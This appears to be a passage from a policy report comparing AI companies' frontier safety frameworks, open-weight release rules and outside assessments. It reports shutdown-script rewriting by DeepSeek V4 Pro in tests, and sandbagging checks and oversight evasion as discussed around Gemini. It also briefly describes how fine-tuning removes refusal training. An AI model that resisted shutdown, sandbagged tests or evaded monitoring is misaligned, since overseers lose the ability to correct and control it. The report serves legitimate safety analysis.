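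annawang considered blocking the training of the next version as well, and decided against it. Developers might submit fewer versions for testing if each one stopped their training. They would also go on finding better methods during the wait, so the next training run could produce a bigger jump in ability. That second objection applies to Anthropic's pretraining delay too.

### How much time the measures gain

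The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, adds that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly. The effect is small because Anthropic is delaying a training run while its research continues. In January, its researchers can start the run with what they have learned since November, recovering much of the lost time.

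The group expects more from waiting periods, because a company would have to wait again with each new model. These are its median estimates, which have wide uncertainty:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

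The longer wait gets a generous assumption, that it applies to every small improvement in a model.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same group's model for a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Häggström (2026) sharply criticizes Anthropic's offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, and supposes that reaching superintelligence might take six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. If all research stopped for 14 days at each generation, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

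All these delays are far shorter than Amodei wanted. Three days is less than 1% of a year, and, as Gould and Bostock note, he argued in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's estimate is right, Anthropic has given up very little of its technical position. It may have given up more commercially, since customers could wait up to six weeks longer for the next model.

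The estimate doesn't measure the improvement in security and alignment, which was the main purpose of the delay. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work and strengthening its security during the delay. If 100 people moved to this work for six weeks, they would do more than eleven person-years of work. That could matter a great deal if it fixes a security flaw that a thief would have used. But the benefit depends on what those people achieve, which is hard to judge from the length of the delay.

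Lifland and his colleagues think the measures are an improvement, but they would go much further. They want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because they expect it would take many years to make the risk very small. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

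### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

A company that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, as 1,386 employees of AI companies pointed out in a July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development across all the leading companies. OpenAI published its own answer, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and co-founder Greg Brockman.

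Downes (2026) quotes the two principles of OpenAI's proposal in his commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which would change as confidence in safety improves and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards at each capability threshold before going further. Downes dismissed the evolving limits as a way of "saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if developers have to meet a demanding test before they raise a limit, but OpenAI hasn't yet described one.

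One of OpenAI's suggested measures is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next word a geometric mean probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. Developers can measure this during pretraining, well before they have a finished model that could attempt a cyberattack or a laboratory task. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a concrete milestone.

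Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*:

- Perplexity is hard to compare across companies.
- It is detached from tests that would tell a developer what to do.
- It misses progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

Larsen and colleagues add that companies could manipulate the score. A developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text worse, so it might stay within the limit while being just as useful or dangerous. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would be good, and harder to exploit than letting a company proceed once it has written a safety case. They would prefer to cap the computing power companies can use for AI research, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model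 is safe enough. Amodei is open to limits on computing but prefers to block training and deployment until safety improves, because this rewards companies for making their models safer.

OpenAI wants the first check to be whether people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has not specified the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass that check, and calls for an agreement that names who reviews the evidence and who can require a pause. Without these details, developers could agree on a perplexity score and still disagree about whether their monitoring was adequate. OpenAI promised in September to limit further losses in monitoring but did not publish a limit.

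An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, is more specific about who would act. It describes four versions of a plan for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities and resume only after meeting safety thresholds. In the weakest version, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree with each other to pause. In the third, a single auditor tests models from several companies, and in the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause. OpenAI's plan looks most like the second version, but it could work in any of the last three ways once someone had set the first threshold.

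## Google DeepMind: early-warning thresholds and safety cases

Google sets an early-warning threshold below each of its main capability thresholds so that it has time to prepare. It does this to try to avoid the position Anthropic was in when it delayed its next training run because its security and alignment work had not kept pace with its models. If a Google model reaches a main threshold, staff write a safety case, which someone inside the company must accept before the model is released.

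These rules are in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs models built by its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The newest version Google DeepMind lists is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. The company published its first version in May 2024 and was the third frontier developer to adopt such a framework, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update.

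### Critical and tracked levels

Google calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels". To set one, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then work out the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so.

| Area | A model reaches the critical level if it | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
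| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm a reasonable expectation | Level 2+ |
| Speeding up AI research | Has been used to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
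| Automating AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights. Google added Level 2+ to defend against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who don't work for a government.

For the first three areas, Google compares the model with a world without generative AI, much as OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons. Unlike OpenAI, Google does not specify how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe.

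Version 3.1 added two "tracked capability levels" for harm that would be significant but not severe, one for weapons and one for misalignment. A model reaches the misalignment level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. The definitions of the critical levels don't include this wording, so the framework leaves open what Google should do if its tests for a critical cyber capability are inconclusive.

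### How the alarm works

Google calls the alarm an "alert threshold". It is slightly below a critical level, and a model that crosses it may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Staff can base the threshold on test scores, expert opinion or other information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes critical when it scores 80% on a hacking test, and that Google's models gain 5 points a month. If Google tests every three months, a model can gain 15 points between tests, so the early-warning threshold should be 65% or lower, leaving a buffer of at least 15 points. If progress then doubles to 10 points a month, a model that scored 64% could reach 80% in about seven weeks, before its next test. Google would have to lower the threshold to 50% or test about every six weeks. The framework provides for both responses if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

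This buffer mainly covers progress between tests and protects less against weak elicitation. If testers in the same example underestimated the model's capability by 20 points, a model already at the critical level would score 60% and would not trigger the alarm. The safety margin in the EU Code must also allow for this kind of error.

Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, but it doesn't commit to a fixed testing interval. After further training, staff check whether the new version is materially more capable, and they repeat the full assessment only if the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. This avoids much repeated work on minor updates. However, the check uses general benchmarks, and scores on these may barely change when a model gets much better at one dangerous skill. Staff may add lighter versions of the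 dangerous-capability tests, though the framework doesn't require them to.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical level, analyses the risk and writes a response plan. Most plans mainly add safeguards. If the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, the plan may instead include moving the alert threshold. In the same situation, version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) suggested adding further assessments. Moving the threshold is reasonable if a test turns out to be too easy, but a company that can move it after a model has reached it is close to choosing its criterion after seeing the results.

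### Gemini 2.5 Pro: an alert without a critical rating

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in spring 2025, reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. In response, Google tested more often and sped up its work on cyber safeguards, but did not withdraw the model.

Google judged that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not yet dangerous enough to need a safety case but that a successor might be, and it used the early warning to prepare.

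That same spring, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not show that the model was far enough below a threshold. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Google's concerned cyberattacks and Anthropic's concerned biological weapons. But Google responded to a model near a threshold by preparing to add safeguards, while Anthropic had them in place at release. Google's approach restricts legitimate users less, but it relies more on tests correctly showing whether a model has crossed the threshold.

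At first, outsiders could not check Google's safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released the model without a safety report, although the company had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about how it carried out such evaluations. An AI governance expert called the short model card that followed "meager". In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, Google promised a detailed technical report, but only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

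A spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". The expert worried that Google might then publish no separate results for versions fine-tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original. People were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro before Google published its reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable.

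### Accepting the risk that remains

If a model reaches no critical or tracked capability level, Google treats its risk as acceptable. If it reaches one for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, staff build safeguards, try to break them and estimate the remaining risk. An "appropriate governance function" must find that risk acceptable before Google releases the model outside the company.

Google doesn't name this function or say who belongs to it. The framework's governance section is one short paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a way to escalate problems. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports the tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but calls the governance section "thin" and criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment. Meta and OpenAI identify who decides, so people know whose judgment to question.

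Google doesn't set a figure for acceptable risk either. It considers how well the safeguards work, how large the release is and how often people have tried similar misuse. It also considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. A rival's poorly protected model can therefore lower the standard that Gemini's safeguards have to meet, though not Gemini's capability rating. Google's framework has no extra condition for such cases. Anthropic needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when a rival's poorly protected model is a major reason for going ahead, and OpenAI's clause on competitors requires a public acknowledgement.

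The security rule is similarly flexible. Google can use the recommended level or decide that weaker security is adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of other developers' comparable models. If every developer relied on that comparison, none would need to reach the recommended level. Google says its recommendations will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

Google requires adequate security, but no deployment safeguards, to continue developing a model. This is fairly mild for a model that has just reached the cyber level, which resembles OpenAI's High threshold more than its Critical one. It is more striking at the top of the scale, where Google could continue developing a model that can replace its own AI researchers if it judged the weights secure enough.

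### What a safety case contains

A model at a critical level needs a safety case in addition to the residual-risk assessment. At a tracked level, the assessment is enough. A safety case has three basic parts, much like the numbered claims in Anthropic's Risk Reports. An invented case for a chatbot with dangerous hacking skills might look like this:

- **Claim:** Releasing the chatbot will not raise the chance of a severe cyberattack above an acceptable level.
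- **Argument:** An attacker would need five separate pieces of forbidden help, and monitoring would close the account before the attacker got them all.
- **Evidence:** Red-teamers took about 10 hours to obtain each piece, and monitoring closed their test accounts after about 20 hours.

Five pieces would take 50 hours, so an attacker with one account would get only two of them. But an attacker with three accounts would have 60 hours, which is enough. The claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate, because the argument assumes that nobody can continue with a new account. A good safety case states that assumption and supports it with evidence, perhaps from tests of the company's identity checks.

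Google DeepMind researchers made a case of this type for Gemini 2.5 Pro, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. They argued in part that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness at the level of the most capable humans to do this, and they used tests of these abilities as evidence.

The argument is again the weak point, because a model that can finish a harmful action before anyone reads the alert may not need much stealth. A safety case based on inability also no longer holds once the model has the ability in question. Its developer then has to argue from safeguards or from the model's good behaviour, and both are harder to demonstrate.

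### The dispute over safety cases

Many industries with dangerous technology use safety cases, but Ziosi and colleagues question whether they suit frontier AI. Safety cases were designed for mature systems and become less useful when the risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. Engineers know most of the ways a familiar machine has failed, but an AI developer could address every hazard on its list and still have left out the most important one. A thorough-looking document may create a false sense of safety, especially about rare failures with enormous consequences.

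Advocates in government, industry and research still want safety cases to be a key input to release decisions. They reply that developers have gaps in their knowledge whether or not they write a safety case. In writing one, the developer has to justify its conclusion and show the assumptions behind it, so other people can find the gaps. Some advocates would also have the developer argue only that the chance of a catastrophe stays below a set threshold during one period of deployment, then argue it again for the next period.

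That reply is convincing if someone with no stake in the release reads the case and tries to refute it, for example by writing the strongest argument for the opposite conclusion. A safety case that only colleagues see could easily produce the false confidence that critics fear. Google's framework requires only a review by the company's own unnamed governance function, and it does not commit Google to publishing safety cases. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments.

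### Internal use and later reviews

Some uses inside Google also need a review. Under version 3.0, a model at a critical level for AI research needed an approved safety case before "large scale internal deployment". Version 3.1 replaced "large scale" with "high-risk", which covers uses such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. The requirement now applies to a dozen researchers who let a model run their experiments, but not to email drafting by thousands of staff. The new test matches the danger more closely, though people can more easily dispute whether a use is high-risk than how many staff are involved.

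Google requires a residual-risk review, but not a safety case, before high-risk internal use of a model at the tracked level for misalignment. If a model has reached only a weapons, cyber or manipulation level, Google requires neither for internal use, because it considers background checks and access limits enough to guard against misuse by its own staff.

A model reaches the critical level for speeding up AI research only after people have used it to make progress substantially faster. The safety case therefore falls due after the research it was supposed to govern has happened. The levels for misalignment and full automation depend on what a model can do, so they may trigger a review sooner.

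After release, incidents and monitoring can lead staff to revise the safeguards, the risk assessment or the safety case. Material changes to the safety case go back to the governance function, and a much more capable version of the model can require a new full assessment. The framework doesn't specify whether Google must restrict the model while it reconsiders.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google first released Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders, as Riley (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. On 13 October, Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The thirteen-day head start is short, since defenders may need longer to repair the flaws they find.

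The framework lets Google give a small group of trusted testers access without a full capability assessment, provided the governance function would accept the risk even if the model had reached a critical level. The framework also treats small releases as less risky in general. Early access for defenders therefore does not prove that Argon had reached the critical cyber level.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is clearest about AI research, where it found no significant end-to-end acceleration. It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. If both findings are right, Argon is below both critical levels for AI research, since one requires substantial acceleration and the other full automation.

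Google can use its own rate of progress as evidence of how much its models speed up AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to try harder to use them for that. This is a fair assumption, but outsiders can't easily check how fast Google's research is progressing or how much of that speed comes from AI.

To limit misuse, Google combined safety training, runtime safeguards, post-launch monitoring, action against abusive accounts and a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. It tested how much harmful cyber and weapons content the safeguards covered and how well they resisted jailbreaks. Outside testers examined Argon for weapons, cyber and manipulation risks.

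Google acknowledges some limits of its assessments. In its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, Google described misalignment as an exploratory area and said it was still checking whether severe risks might arise in other areas. The Argon report discusses whether the model recognised weapons tests or deliberately did badly on them, and it lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of loss of control. Separating these assumptions from the findings is good practice because a reader who doubts one can see which conclusions depend on it.

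Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that on 29 October Google again gave defenders first access to a new model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The framework does not require Google to release models in this order, so Google could drop the practice without changing its rules.

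## Open-weight developers: deciding when a release cannot be undone

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't withdraw them later, because anyone who has downloaded the files can copy them and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see how the model is used. By contrast, when Google gave cybersecurity defenders Gemini 4 Argon thirteen days before everyone else, it could still have tightened the filters or cancelled the wider release.

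### Why "proceed and monitor" is not available

Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people already have, so a shared jailbreak can enable misuse indefinitely, according to FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model. When a company hosts its model, it can block a new jailbreak after users find it. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but people who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

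Mistakes in testing do more harm when a release cannot be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers overlook a serious flaw in a model's safeguards. If the company hosts the model and fixes the flaw after 30 days, attackers have a month to exploit it. If the company publishes the weights and people use the model for two years, attackers have about 24 times as long. A test that is good enough for a hosted release may therefore be much too weak for an open one.

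The safety margin also matters more for open-weight models. If better tools make a model more dangerous after release, the developer of a hosted model can strengthen safeguards or restrict access, but an open-weight developer can apply what it learns only to its next model.

### Testing safeguards that users can remove

The filters on a developer's servers don't come with the weights. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published tests of a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite a script for shutting it down in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, as they would be for anyone running the model at home.

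According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek commissioned the tests but could not revise or veto the findings. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the model was safer than its predecessor, but that its protections were still fragile against attempts to bypass them.

Refusal training does come with the weights, but users can undo it. They collect dangerous requests with helpful answers and train the model on these until it stops refusing. This takes far less computing than building the model, because the knowledge is already there. A realistic test of an open-weight model therefore has four steps:

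1. Turn off the filters.
2. Train the model to stop refusing.
3. Train it further on the dangerous skill and give it suitable tools.
4. Compare what it can now do with the capability threshold.

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. This hardly matters if the model is safely below the risk threshold without them, but refusal training would not make a model above it safe to release. The post-mitigation assessment therefore gives almost the same result as the pre-mitigation one, except for the effect of any safeguards that survive retraining.

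Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained the model on biological-threat tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the High threshold in both areas. This is the right kind of evidence, although attackers can keep trying for years after the testers have finished.

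Meta's framework assumes that attackers can retrain any model Meta releases openly. DeepSeek's test seems weaker. *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026) reports that its "guardrail-free" evaluation switches off the protections at the service layer. The evaluation doesn't appear to include retraining, so a model could pass because it still refuses harmful requests, even though users can remove that safeguard by retraining it.

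### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek's record on safety testing was poor until recently. It did not appear to have done any before releasing V3.2 in December 2025, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave the company a failing grade.

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for managing systemic risk. The company restated its commitment to open weights but set conditions for publishing them. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported that the document was gone from DeepSeek's website by the next day, so people had to rely on saved copies. DeepSeek may be revising the policy or may have reconsidered it, and it isn't clear whether the rules are in force.

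DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU Code has the same four risk categories, but includes nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. In each area, staff assess what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available for a given type of release reduce the risk enough. DeepSeek approves hosted access and open weights separately, so a model can be approved for hosted access but not for open-weight release.

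To set the conditions for open weights, DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed models that people can use through a developer's servers. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes the three tiers that result:

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual risk assessment |
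| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; guardrail-free testing; consideration of a staged release; approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval by the committee |

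A model is therefore at the frontier if it matches the leading closed models in one dangerous area, whatever its overall ranking. A model that was mediocre at most things but unusually good at virology would be L3 for biological risk. This rule is sensible because an average score could hide a single dangerous ability.

The tier depends on which tests DeepSeek chooses. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 did worse on some benchmarks that DeepSeek's own report didn't include, including one for cybersecurity. DeepSeek had an interest in making its model look strong in that report, but when it assigns a tier, it has an interest in making the model look weak, because a model that seems to trail its rivals is easier to publish. DeepSeek could commit to its benchmarks in advance, as CAISI did.

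### The safety margin and who judges it

For an L3 model, the red-line analysis must show that the residual risk is below the red line by a safety margin, which DeepSeek must record internally. When staff estimate risk, they note how severe and likely the harm is, how uncertain they are and why, what this release adds to the risk, and what it contributes cumulatively.

If the evidence is too weak to show a margin, the weights stay private, much as Anthropic's 2024 rule required stricter safeguards in case of doubt. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no numerical limit, ChinaTechNews reports, so an optimistic evaluator could find a margin in fairly weak evidence. DeepSeek promises a model card with a summary of the test results and its reasons for the release, but it doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the margin.

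The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. According to 观察者网, they come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts. DeepSeek requires the staff who test a model to be independent of those who manage its release. This independence should protect the test results from commercial pressure, but the committee that acts on them includes people who build and sell the models.

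If DeepSeek can't show the margin, it may still offer the model through its website and API, provided the model passes the separate review for hosted use. If it judges the residual risk of a release unacceptable, it won't go ahead, and can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

### Green, yellow and red zones

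DeepSeek bases its red lines on version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The analysis considers where a model will run, who or what might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. Publishing the weights creates the worst case for the first two, because anyone can then run the model anywhere, so the release decision depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

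In the framework's 2025 version, a red line marks intolerable risk and a yellow line gives early warning. Together they create three zones, each with its own decision:

- **Green:** deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** strengthen the safeguards and control the deployment.
- **Red:** suspend development, deployment or both.

These decisions fit hosted models much better than open-weight ones. Even a green model needs continuous monitoring, which a developer can't do on other people's computers. The developer also can't control deployment once the weights are public, so on a strict reading, no yellow model should have open weights. DeepSeek's rule is more permissive, since a model past the yellow line could still have a documented margin below the red one.

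In July 2025 the laboratory tested leading models and found none in the red zone. Its main results were:

| Risk area | Where the models were |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication and strategic deception | Mostly green, with some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Mostly yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow could not be excluded for most models |

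Under the strict reading, the persuasion results alone would therefore have ruled out open weights for most of these models. The biological tests could not rule out danger, which is more worrying for an open release than the persuasion results, because further testing might have shown the danger only after thousands of people had the weights.

Such placements go out of date quickly. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the laboratory's assessment on 15 February 2026 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, citing how rapidly models' general capabilities were evolving. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported later that year that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or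 dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it. A green rating for the models of July 2025 is therefore little evidence that a model like GLM-5.2 is safe.

### Between publishing and withholding

A developer with a worrying model has several choices short of keeping it entirely to itself.

A company can **delay releasing the weights** by hosting the model first and publishing the weights some months later. This gives defenders time to repair the flaws that the model can find, and the company learns how people try to misuse it. But the hosted model runs behind filters that the company can still change, so months of use without incident provide little evidence of what a retrained copy would do.

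**The company can offer only hosted access.** It then keeps its filters, its monitoring and its power to close accounts or withdraw the model. However, users cannot keep sensitive data on their own machines when they use the model, and outside researchers cannot inspect it directly. The company must also protect the weights, because someone who stole them could publish them.

A developer can publish a smaller model instead of its largest one. The smaller model is usually less capable, but many users don't need the largest. It is also cheaper to run and retrain, so more people can misuse whatever ability it has. Training it on the larger model's answers may pass on some of the dangerous skills, so the smaller model needs its own tests.

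The company can **filter dangerous material out of the training data**, so the model has no hidden knowledge for users to unlock. Among these choices, filtering gives published weights the most durable protection, but attackers can still supply the missing documents or train the model on them. It works better for biology than for hacking, which is hard to separate from ordinary programming. The company also has to decide to filter before training, when it doesn't yet know how dangerous the model will be.

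A company can try to remove an ability from a finished model. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent recently announced that they would reduce the cyberattack capabilities of their advanced models because of the risks of open weights. Whether this works depends on how easily users can train the ability back in, so the removal needs the same retraining test as refusals.

Delay and hosted access keep the decision open, which is a strong reason to prefer them when the evidence is weak.

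### When similar weights are already public

The usual argument for releasing a dangerous model is that people can already download one like it. An attacker gains nothing from a second model that is no better than the first, while researchers and businesses may gain a good deal. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1 performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 on most public benchmarks, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. If DeepSeek had kept V4's weights private, an attacker could have used Kimi or GLM instead.

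The argument is strongest for a model that is clearly weaker than a public one in every dangerous area. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) applies similar reasoning to theft, requiring certain protections for unreleased weights only if the model is at least as capable as some open-weight model on the market. This is reasonable because people don't need to steal a model when they can download a better one for free.

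The argument that a release adds little risk because other models are already available is weaker when those models are only "similar" to the new one. Two models with the same average score can have different strengths, and an attacker can use both. The new model may also be cheaper to run or easier to retrain. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases at least requires the company to publicly acknowledge a decision made on these grounds.

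A more serious problem is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best open-weight model scores 50 on a weapons test and the best closed model scores 70. After a full L2 review, a company publishes a model that scores 53. Under DeepSeek's rules, a rival's model that scores 52 would have needed the same review before that release, but would now be L1. Six developers could raise the best open-weight score from 50 to 68 if each in turn published a model three points better than the last.

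Closed models also move DeepSeek's upper boundary. If the best closed score rises from 70 to 85, an open-weight candidate that scores 75 drops from L3 to L2. It still needs a red-line analysis, but DeepSeek's rules no longer explicitly require a documented margin, even though the model is just as dangerous. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. If that gap persists, DeepSeek's models may seldom reach the tier with the strictest condition.

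The main advantage of the red lines is that they don't change when competitors release new models. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for models rated L2 or higher. If another company publishes a model that crosses a red line, a slightly weaker DeepSeek model would be rated L1 and could skip the analysis, even if it crosses the same line.

DeepSeek's record of cumulative contribution could correct for this if the committee gives it real weight. A fixed baseline like OpenAI's would be more reliable, because the sixth model in the example would count as an 18-point increase rather than a three-point one. But a fixed baseline would eventually block even releases that add nothing.

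## Outside assessors and the dispute over who should decide

At Meta, OpenAI and DeepSeek, the company's own employees decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Outsiders grade the companies' rules, comment on their risk reports and test models before release. Since late 2026, some have also worked inside OpenAI for weeks or months. None of these roles has given them the power to stop a release.

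### Grading the rules

SaferAI, the nonprofit that tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2, also graded twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses 65 weighted criteria in four groups that count equally. It scores each criterion from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention it, to 100%, and gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

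| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
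| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Best answer on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that matches the best score any company achieved on each criterion. It would score three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting rules that a competitor already has. The gap is widest for governance, where the median is 20%. The imaginary company scores lowest on analysing and evaluating risks, which suggests that no company yet has a good method for it.

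The order of the companies matters less than the general level of their scores. Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind could disappear if another reader gave a vague promise 25% instead of 50%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't easily examine that limit or notice when the company relaxes it. They want each company to state how effective its safeguards must be at a given level of risk, explain why that would keep the remaining risk tolerable, and pause if it can't make its safeguards that effective.

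The frameworks also dealt poorly with uncertainty. No company published the probability and severity of its risk scenarios, and almost all scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not already on their lists. Safety margins, which help when a company has underestimated a known danger, don't protect against dangers nobody is measuring.

Most companies kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell who made the final decision or could veto it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail.

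These scores measure what companies promise, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless company with a long one. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A company can also earn credit for a capability threshold that is too high to flag any model. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

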